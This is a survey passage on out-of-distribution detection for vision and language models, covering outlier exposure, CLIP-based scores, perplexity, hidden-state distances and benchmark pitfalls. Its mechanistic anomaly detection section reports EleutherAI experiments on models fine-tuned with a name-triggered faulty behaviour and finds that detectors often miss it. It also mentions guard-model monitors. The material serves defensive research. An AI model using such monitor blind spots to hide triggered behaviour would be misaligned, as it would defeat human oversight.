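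*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network's earlier layers help detect unfamiliar inputs. The study took features from the intermediate layers of several kinds of vision model, fed them to the model's own final classification or projection step, and computed a confidence score at each depth. The last layer was usually the best, and the few exceptions depended on the model. Averaging the scores from three to six layers helped CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but did almost nothing for vision transformers trained on class labels, whose earlier layers gave nearly equal probabilities to every class. Those near-equal probabilities may partly result from the test itself, because the final step had not been trained on features from earlier layers.

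Capelli and colleagues avoid that problem by fitting a separate model to each layer. They compress the layer's activations, group the training images into clusters, and record which classes each cluster tends to contain. A new image gets a class estimate at every layer, and the score compares this sequence with the typical sequence for the class the network finally predicts. They report that their method beats earlier ones on two networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer, at detecting wrong answers and adversarial attacks as well as OOD inputs.

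An older multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance has the drawback of needing OOD examples to fit a small model that combines the distances from different layers. Capelli and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound when those examples come from the same dataset as the test examples, and regard using a different dataset as the realistic case.

### Training with known outliers

If a team is willing to retrain, it can show the network unfamiliar inputs and teach it to be unsure about them. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss:

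$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_{\text{in}}, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled training data. The second measures how far the predicted probabilities for an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ are from $U$, which gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. After training, even the plain softmax score should work better as a detector.

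Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. They train the network with a penalty for familiar images whose energy is above one limit and for outliers whose energy is below a second, higher limit, which separates the two groups. Using outliers from a very large collection of small web images, they reduced the average FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 network to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. They first removed any images that also appear in CIFAR, because otherwise the network would have been trained to treat some of the images it was supposed to recognise as outliers.

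The extra term acts only on the outliers in the training set, so its effect has to generalize to other unfamiliar inputs. A skin classifier trained with buses and landscapes as outliers will learn to be unsure about them, but it could do this by checking whether the picture contains any skin, which would not help it flag a scar. Photographs of eczema would probably be more useful outliers, because the network could become unsure about them only by learning something about what distinguishes one skin condition from another.

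Wan and colleagues' results partly fit this picture. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from 597 other classes of Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reduced the softmax score's FPR95 from 54.8% to 30.7% on near-OOD images, but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on far-OOD images, which included handwritten digits and house numbers. The far-OOD images may have been, unexpectedly, the harder ones because one of the two near-OOD test sets was also Tiny ImageNet. Its test classes didn't overlap with the outlier classes, but the images were of much the same kind.

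Resemblance isn't enough by itself, though. For the network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs from the other 800 as outliers lowered the near-OOD figure only from 54.8% to 52.6% and left the far-OOD figure at about 35%, even though those photographs seem a sensible choice. The falls were largest on CIFAR-10, from 48.2% to 19.8% for near-OOD and from 31.7% to 13.1% for far-OOD, so someone who read only those results would expect far too much.

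AOE, Wan and colleagues' own method, changes the labels that the outliers get. They object that equal probabilities ignore how an outlier relates to the known classes. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus is much more like a truck than a cat, but equal probabilities train the network to treat all three alike. AOE instead uses the network's own prediction for the outlier, softened with a temperature. For logits of 0, 0 and 4, the ordinary softmax gives "truck" a probability of 0.96. A temperature of 4 lowers this to 0.58, so the prediction is less confident but still favors "truck". The method learns the temperature during training, balancing the goal of keeping softened predictions close to uniform against that of keeping ordinary predictions close to the softened ones.

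This lowered FPR95 by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points compared with standard outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD FPR95 barely changed, while far-OOD FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%. Fixing the temperature in advance worked about as well in some cases, but results on CIFAR-100 varied widely between training runs.

Outliers aren't always worth collecting. LogitNorm uses none and keeps the size of the logits constant during training. In the same experiments on 200 ImageNet classes, its FPR95 on far-OOD images was 25.3%, better than AOE's 33.1%. AOE did better on near-OOD images, with an FPR95 of 50.8% compared with LogitNorm's 57.8%.

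## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to vision-language and language models

A hospital that trains its own skin classifier can look through the training images and confirm that none shows a scar, but it usually can't do this if it builds on a large pre-trained model. CLIP, which matches images with captions, learned from 400 million image–text pairs, and most developers of language models don't publish their training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) points out that without this text, one can't directly check whether a statement is OOD for a language model.

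Checking the pre-training data might not help much anyway. CLIP's training images very likely include scars, but none of the eight diagnoses is correct for a scar. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines OOD relative to the task's class names, regardless of what the pre-training data contained. When a task has no list of classes, as with most uses of language models, researchers collect a trusted set of examples and measure how far new inputs are from it.

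One pre-trained model may get a better detection score than another because it has a better detector, or only because it already recognises more of the "unknown" objects. This makes scores harder to compare between models. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) observes that benchmarks fix the boundary between ID and OOD in advance and don't compare how well different pre-trained models recognise the same concepts. Even a huge training set leaves many difficult inputs. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 93.1% on ID images and 58.3% on one set of OOD images.

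### Maximum concept matching

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\mathcal{I}$ and a text encoder $\mathcal{T}$, which turn images and sentences into vectors of the same length. Training moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify an image, a user puts each class name into a sentence $t_c$, such as "this is a photo of a melanoma", and computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

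$$s_c(x) = \frac{\mathcal{I}(x)\cdot\mathcal{T}(t_c)}{\lVert\mathcal{I}(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathcal{T}(t_c)\rVert}$$

CLIP predicts the class with the highest similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training images for the task. A new task needs only new class names. Like an ordinary classifier, though, CLIP assigns one of the listed names even to an image that fits none of them.

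Ming and colleagues' detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 1. CLIP's similarities lie in a narrow range. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, put them at around 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones. With differences this small, the softmax is nearly flat, and for $K$ classes

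$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\big(1 + s_{\max}(x) - \bar{s}(x)\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all the classes. The score therefore depends on how far the best label stands out from the average one, much like ODIN's score at a high temperature.

Suppose a familiar image has similarities of 0.26, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 to four class names, and an unfamiliar one has 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24. The unfamiliar image has the higher maximum, so raw similarity ranks the two in the wrong order. MCM gives the familiar image 0.281 and the unfamiliar one 0.254, because the unfamiliar image matches every label about equally well. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, adding the softmax lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%. The softmax exaggerates the gaps between scores, which is often a drawback in an ordinary classifier. It helps here because CLIP's training leaves those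 gaps small.

Results depend heavily on the task. FPR95 was 0.08% when the familiar classes were car models and the OOD images showed wildlife, scenery and textures, which are easy to tell from cars. A harder test used ten ImageNet classes as familiar and twenty similar ones as OOD, such as dogs against wolves, and FPR95 was still only 5.0%. Having so few familiar classes probably helped. When Jiang and colleagues ran MCM with 100 familiar classes and ten OOD ones, FPR95 was 60.0%.

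MCM beats several methods that require training, as Ming and colleagues emphasise. But in their ImageNet results for the larger of two CLIP models, the energy score with a trained final layer did better, with an FPR95 of 29.4% against 38.2% for MCM. A team with labelled images should probably use them to train that layer.

The wording of the sentences matters too. Averaging the text vectors from five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a" followed by the class name, lowered the 38.2% to 35.2%. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) noticed in *GL-MCM* that existing methods are also limited by assuming one centred object per image. A street photograph might contain both a familiar car and an unfamiliar animal, so they add scores computed from local parts of the image.

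### Negative labels

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by whether they use OOD images and whether they use text describing OOD classes. MCM uses neither. The text is easier to obtain than the images, because a dictionary already contains words for most things that might appear in an image.

NegLabel, Jiang and colleagues' method, starts from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words. It computes the similarity of every word to every class name and keeps the 10,000 words that are least similar to the classes. To prevent one odd class name from ruling out a useful word, it uses the 95th percentile of a word's similarities instead of the maximum. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of class names and $\mathcal{N}$ the set of negative labels, the score is

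$$s_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}} e^{s_c(x)/\tau} + \sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}} e^{s_n(x)/\tau}}$$

This time $\tau$ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the score a lot. With one class name and one negative label, a similarity of 0.28 to the class name and 0.23 to the negative label gives a score of 0.993, and swapping them gives 0.007. NegLabel also splits the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores, which limits how much an accidental match can affect the result.

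The numerator sums over all the classes, so a dog doesn't look unfamiliar just because the model confuses two breeds. For the same reason, the score, like energy, is a poor way to catch wrong diagnoses.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many labels with a simplified model. Suppose each negative label matches a familiar image with probability 0.01 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.02. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14, so the groups barely overlap. This assumes that the labels are independent and equally informative, which can't remain true indefinitely as more are added. In their experiments, FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then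 rose to 31.7% with 50,000 as the selection began to include words closer to the classes.

On the same ImageNet test, MCM's FPR95 was 43.9%. Choosing 10,000 words at random reduced it to 34.7%, so about half of NegLabel's improvement didn't depend on careful selection. NegLabel reduced FPR95 from 32.2% to 1.9% on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, perhaps because WordNet contains so many species names, but only from 58.5% to 43.6% on textures.

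The selection rule looks like a problem for a skin clinic. "Scar" and "eczema" would be excellent negative labels, but a rule that prefers distant words is likely to drop them because they are close in meaning to the diagnoses. *NegAS* (2026), which extends negative labels to object detection, has a language model propose the candidates but also keeps the least similar ones. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that the usual selection rules capture meaning and handle false negatives poorly, and proposes a statistical correction.

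Independent tests have been less favourable than the original ones. *COOkeD* (2025) found a wide gap between near-OOD and far-OOD performance for every CLIP-based detector it compared. With textures as the familiar data, none reached an AUROC above 0.70 on near-OOD images. On textures and aerial photographs, NegLabel often did worse than MCM, especially on near-OOD images. Adding a classifier trained on the familiar data narrowed the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD performance. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that CLIP-based methods performed significantly worse under covariate shift and on more realistic data. Jiang and colleagues had found NegLabel robust to changes of style, but they tested it on altered versions of ImageNet with the same four OOD datasets as before.

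Far-OOD benchmarks may no longer measure progress well. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model and reports an average FPR95 of 4.33% with birds, cars, food and pets as the familiar data. MCM's 2022 figures on those four datasets average 2.7%. The OOD images may have differed, but both error rates are low enough to leave little room for improvement on such tests.

### Perplexity

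For a language model, the obvious equivalent of confidence is the probability it assigns to its own output. If $x$ is the input and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the output's tokens (words or pieces of words), the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

Perplexity is higher when a model gives the tokens in an input lower probabilities. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 4 if every token gets 0.25. High perplexity should therefore mark an unfamiliar input.

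*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) tested whether perplexity could detect unfamiliar inputs to a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. Perplexity detected informal stories from Reddit fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, which is below chance, because summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles.

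One of the model's common failures suggests why. For some CNN articles, the entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity measures how predictable the output is, so a stock sentence like this can have low perplexity whatever the article is about.

The perplexity of the input is more informative about pre-training. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that, for the open model OLMo, perplexity correlates strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in OLMo's public training corpus. But common wording doesn't make an input suitable for a particular task. A recipe written in ordinary English could have low perplexity but be very different from the news articles a summariser was trained on.

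### Distances between hidden states

Ren and colleagues instead measured distances between the model's internal representations. They averaged the final-layer vectors of all the input tokens into one vector $z$, did this for 10,000 training articles, and fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to the results. The score for a new article starts from its squared Mahalanobis distance $\mathrm{MD}(z)$ to that distribution. They then subtracted the distance to a background distribution fitted to ordinary web text:

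$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

A higher relative distance means a less familiar input. Suppose one article has a distance of 900 from BBC news and 950 from general web text, and another has distances of 700 and 600. The second article is closer to BBC news than the first, but it is even closer to web text, so its relative distance is +100, compared with −50 for the first. Subtracting the distance from web text raised the AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

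Applying the same procedure to the output tokens raised it further, to 0.958. Low-quality summaries, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the reference summaries, which may be why detection worked better on the output. A simple classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web text reached 0.997 using the input alone. However, the classifier gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores, while the relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and casual dialogue. That ordering is useful if the operator wants to accept small shifts and reject large ones.

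On English–French translation, the relative distance had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, but below 0.4 on the ninth, which consisted of legal texts. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so the model's representations may reflect vocabulary more than subject.

An operator may not want to reject every unfamiliar input, since a summariser trained on BBC news might handle many CNN articles well. Ren and colleagues therefore also studied selective generation, in which the system withholds only outputs predicted to be poor. They judged the quality of summaries with human ratings. Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar inputs but became unreliable on shifted ones, where combining it with the distance-based OOD score worked much better. The distance therefore contained information about quality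 that perplexity lacked, and an explanation score would also have to add such information.

Averaging the tokens discards information, as average pooling does in image networks. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that the Mahalanobis distance can't separate familiar from unfamiliar texts when their averages are the same, and replaces the fixed average with a learned weighting of the tokens. The method can be trained on familiar text alone or with examples of unfamiliar text as well.

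Similar tools are now used for chatbots. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trains guard models to label conversations as safe or unsafe, and tests perplexity, disagreement among several guards, and Mahalanobis distance as signs that a conversation is unlike the guards' training set. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares whole collections of prompts, which suits an operator who wants to know whether users' requests have changed.

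Detectors trained to recognise wrong answers can fail on unfamiliar data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's hidden states to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The classifier usually beat a plain linear one on the kind of questions it was trained on. When trained on two sets of questions and tested on a third, both performed poorly, probably because the sets differed in answer format and type of error.

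### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A detector could also examine how the model produced its output and flag the input if that process was unusual. Paul Christiano described this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model may predict identical images, but the reason for them is different.

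More generally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output and $D$ a set of trusted inputs. The method first finds an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of how $f$ varies on $D$. Given a new input $x^*$, it then works out how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$ the same explanation accounts for. If much of the deviation remains unexplained, the input is anomalous.

The proposal depends on a definition of "explanation" that can be computed, and Christiano wrote that no adequate one existed. He also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. The center still describes its work as theoretical research on formal explanations of neural networks.

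Detecting anomalous behavior in a model is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Christiano notes that a model might behave anomalously on an ordinary input, or normally on an outlier.

### EleutherAI's experiments

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, uses statistics in place of the missing theory. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other simple topics in two ways. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to apply a faulty rule, which sometimes gave the right answer anyway, when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

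The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts, with four of the names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, with twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. The detector had to give the Bob-like prompts higher anomaly scores.

Johnston and colleagues compared two main kinds of features. One was the model's activations. The other was a list of attributions, which estimated how much the output would change if each attention head (a unit that passes information between words) gave its average response instead of its actual one. They used attribution patching, which approximates this effect with a gradient. If $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_h$ its average,

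$$e_h(x) \approx (\bar{a}_h - a_h(x))\cdot\nabla_{a_h}\big(S_{\text{yes}}(x) - S_{\text{no}}(x)\big)$$

where $S_{\text{yes}}$ and $S_{\text{no}}$ are the logits for the two possible answers. The result is an attribution map over the model's components instead of the input's pixels. A standard outlier score then measured how far each map was from the trusted ones. One such score was Mahalanobis distance. Another was the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours.

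The average AUROCs were:

| Model | Features | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Activations | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| Mistral 7B | Attributions | 0.850 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations | 0.762 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attributions | 0.730 | 0.639 |

Attributions worked about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama, but they captured something different. Across question sets and layers, the results of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation-based and an attribution-based detector. In some cases activations were no better than chance and attributions were modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

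Combining activations with attributions did not beat activations alone on average. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes an earlier run on Mistral in which Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 with activations and 0.805 with attributions. Joining the two lists of features gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. On the questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule disagreed, joining the features did slightly better than activations alone (0.869 against 0.856), but with so many comparisons, a difference this small could be due to chance. A method that learned when to rely on each score might do better than these simple combinations.

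For Llama, AUROC averaged over detectors was about 0.9 or higher on every kind of arithmetic, but close to chance or below on every other topic. Llama had failed to learn the two behaviours on some of those other topics, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned them for city populations and sentiment, and the averages there were still only 0.494 and 0.528. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concluded that models could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and announced that the group was giving the work a lower priority.

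These AUROCs measure how well a detector separates Bob-like from Alice-like questions, not how well it finds unfamiliar inputs. Every test question was harder than the trusted ones and used a new name, so even the Alice-like questions, which counted as normal, were unfamiliar. A detector that flagged all unfamiliar questions equally would have had an AUROC of 0.5. In Mistral's activations for the population questions, one direction separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts and another separated easy from hard questions.

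The experiments also gave each model a second way of answering, but an ordinary unfamiliar input may not trigger a different way of answering. A skin classifier that mistakes a pink scar for a carcinoma may process it just as it processes a real carcinoma. If so, even a perfect mechanistic detector would have nothing to flag. Johnston and colleagues call their manipulations quite artificial and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

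EleutherAI also tried the detectors on image classifiers without a planted behaviour, using adversarial images as the anomalies. On a standard classifier, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of about 0.8 at some layers. On a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, detectors using activations did no better than chance, and those using attributions did only marginally better.

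## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

A detector can do very well on one network and very badly on another, as ASH and ReAct did, so a team has to test candidate detectors on its own network, with images like the ones it expects to receive.

### Listing the expected shifts

Hodge and colleagues start from the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered well.

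They also list reasons why familiar things may look different. A camera can blur, its mounting can loosen, or fog can be thicker than the designers planned for. Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to photograph in advance. For the skin clinic, the list might include scars and eczema, a new camera, ink marks, rulers and blank frames.

Unfamiliar objects in familiar settings should be tested separately. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on images of dogs mostly on grass, foxes mostly among autumn leaves, and wolves mostly in snow. A cat on grass is harder to flag than a cat on a laptop because the network has learned to associate grass with dogs. A scar photographed with the clinic's usual camera and lighting is a similar case, so the test images of scars should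 come from the clinic's own cameras.

### Choosing the test images

Most image researchers test on public datasets, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, looked at more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD data. Their benchmark fixes four ID datasets, each with near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and compares about 40 methods on them. They left out two older sets of resized images because visible artefacts made detection trivial. Each near-OOD group includes images from the same source as the ID data, so that a detector can't succeed just by detecting a difference in source.

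On ImageNet, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.760 for near-OOD images and 0.852 for far-OOD images. ASH, the best post hoc detector there, reached 0.782 and 0.957, so most of its advantage was on far-OOD images. The near-OOD images here are harder partly by definition, because ImageNet has too many classes to sort OOD sets by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how well detectors did on them.

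Some images in the common OOD test sets for ImageNet aren't OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each set and counted those showing an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The share was 59.5% for Places, 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. Sometimes the labels overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlaps are clear only from the image, as when a photograph of stripes shows a zebra.

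This contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, especially the better ones. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, which counted as a missed OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the flying fox as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the image counted as correctly flagged.

If a share $q$ of the "OOD" images are really familiar, a perfect detector that scores them like any other familiar image will rank them correctly only half the time, so its AUROC can't exceed $1 - q/2$. By this rough calculation, the limit for SSB-hard is 0.79. OpenOOD v1.5 uses SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so contamination may explain part of the low near-OOD scores. The limit isn't strict, because many of the overlooked objects are partly hidden and a real detector may not recognise them.

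Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images by eye. ImageNet-OOD is also hand-checked and has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A clinic would need a dermatologist to check its images in the same way, since a photograph of a scar may also contain a mole.

Artificial images are easy to add to a test. Bitterwolf and colleagues generated simple ones, like those a broken camera might produce, and surprisingly many detectors failed to flag them, including some that did well on real photographs.

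### Keeping tuning data apart from test data

Testing a detector on outliers that overlap with those used to build it inflates the results. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes of training outliers also appeared in the test, which Zhang and colleagues say turned OOD detection into trivial supervised classification.

Tuning can leak information too. If researchers try 50 settings and report the one that does best on the test outliers, part of its lead is luck. Zhang and colleagues say ODIN has this problem, because its designers tuned it on images from the same datasets they tested on. In OpenOOD v1.5, the training, tuning and test outliers share no classes. Under these rules, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.829, below the 0.880 of the softmax score it was meant to improve on. The networks and test sets also differed from the originals, so the change in tuning may not fully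 explain ODIN's weaker result.

Even OpenOOD v1.5 is easier than real use, because its tuning images for ImageNet come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets. A stricter test would use a kind of shift that was left out of tuning. For example, the skin clinic could tune its detector on images of eczema and images from a new camera, then test it on images with scars and ink.

### Reporting results by kind of shift

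A single average can hide large differences between shifts and datasets. ASH led on ImageNet, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.753. Nearest neighbours led the post hoc detectors on CIFAR-10 with 0.906, but on ImageNet it reached 0.711, below the 0.760 of the softmax score.

Changes in appearance can lower nearly every detector's AUROC. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet test, most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points. For the softmax score, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. AUROC probably fell because the detectors flagged known objects that looked different.

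Zhang and colleagues count these flags as errors, which seems too harsh for an operator who wants to avoid wrong answers. The network's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the enlarged set, so many of the flagged answers may have been wrong. A better evaluation would report these images separately and split them by whether the network classified them correctly.

### Whether any detector leads throughout

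Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested how the best detector depends on the network and its training. They compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They trained each network on four sets of small photographs, with five random seeds, and tested it on six OOD sets.

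One study used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the training data, then grouped the sets into near, middle and far with a clustering algorithm rather than by judgement. The same photographs of house numbers were in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR and the far group for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. Because small differences between detectors are often due to chance, the study reported a group of top detectors for each condition that a statistical test couldn't tell apart.

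| Task | Frequent leaders on VGG-13 | Frequent leaders on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on familiar images | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Near-OOD | Energy and highest logit | No consistent leader |
| Middle distance | Energy, and distance from class averages or decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | Distance from class averages or decision boundaries | Mainly residual scores |

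The reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. No score was best in every setting. Mahalanobis++, which had the best average in Müller and Hein's ImageNet comparison, was rarely in the leading group on these smaller datasets, but on ImageNet networks it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other.

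Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict, without using OOD data, which scores would do well on a network. Their predictor measures how tightly the training features cluster around their class averages and how well those averages line up with the last layer's weights. They fitted it on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The best score on the predicted shortlist came closer to the best available score than any fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%.

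The shortlist is of limited use because it contained about eight of the 22 scores, and a team can't tell which of the eight is best without testing them on OOD images. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

### How the colour of an artefact affects detection

The colour of a pen mark can change which detectors score best. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tested 40 detectors on images with artefacts such as ink, comparing artefacts that resembled the region the model relies on with those that didn't. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

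Most of the images were skin photographs. The researchers trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions using 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts. Their OOD images were 2,358 photographs with ink and 8,964 with colour charts. Lesions in the dataset are reddish brown on average, so the researchers counted red ink as similar in colour to the lesions, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. They counted red, orange and yellow charts as similar. They tried 3,795 detector configurations and reported the best one for each detector, so the absolute scores are probably optimistic.

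Most detectors did worse on dissimilar colours. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Over both kinds of artefact, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on dissimilar colours, while confidence-based ones lost 1.5. (The paper counts detectors that use the last feature layer, such as ReAct and ASH, as confidence-based.) Averaging the paper's results for individual detectors shows that most of this difference came from the ink:

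| Average AUROC | Red ink | Other ink | Lesion-like charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 feature-based detectors | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 13 confidence-based detectors | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With red ink, the feature-based detectors did slightly better on average, but with other colours of ink they did much worse. On the charts, they did much better whatever the colour. A clinic that tested only with red ink could therefore choose the wrong kind of detector for black ink.

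The other ten detectors either needed special training or used a separate model. Their drops were about the same on average as those of the feature-based detectors but varied more. One of the ten, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct the image, was the only detector of the 40 with no drop on any of the three skin tests.

Photographs with black charts might differ from those with red charts in other ways, so the researchers recoloured the charts and left the rest of each image unchanged. Detection was still generally better when the chart had a lesion-like colour.

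They also changed the region that the model relied on. In chest X-rays, an enlarged heart appears as a large bright area. With networks trained to recognise it, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was an average of 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the networks. This made the dark squares easier to detect, and the AUROC was 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. This is strong evidence for the effect, because the brightness of the squares alone can't explain the reversal.

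Tests on photographs of pills and metal nuts showed the same trend. On the nuts, the AUROC of nearest neighbours fell from 0.71 for similar ink to 0.37 for dissimilar ink. But these tests had only 18 and 16 OOD images, so the individual figures are unreliable.

The researchers think this happens because colour mostly affects feature directions in which the training images already vary a lot. They found a moderate rank correlation (0.47) between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to artefact colour. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it gives little weight to changes in high-variance directions. Nearest neighbours doesn't divide by the variance, but the training features are spread out along these directions, so an altered image's features may still be close to those of a training image.

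Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors, even when the team identified the directions with colour charts and tested on ink. However, finding these directions requires example artefacts in several colours. Light random colour changes during training raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours on dissimilar ink from 0.70 to 0.77 but made some other detectors worse, and heavy changes lowered the network's own accuracy by 5.5 points.

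The dissimilar colours also matter clinically, because classification accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower with black ink. A test set should therefore contain each expected artefact in several colours, with a separate result for each colour.

### Why a good OOD detector can miss wrong answers

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, scored 16 post hoc detectors on both OOD detection and failure detection. Their OOD images were 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 breast ultrasound images with annotations. They trained the networks on images without these artefacts. The AUROCs for ResNet-18 included:

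| Detector | Skin: OOD | Skin: wrong answers | Ultrasound: OOD | Ultrasound: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
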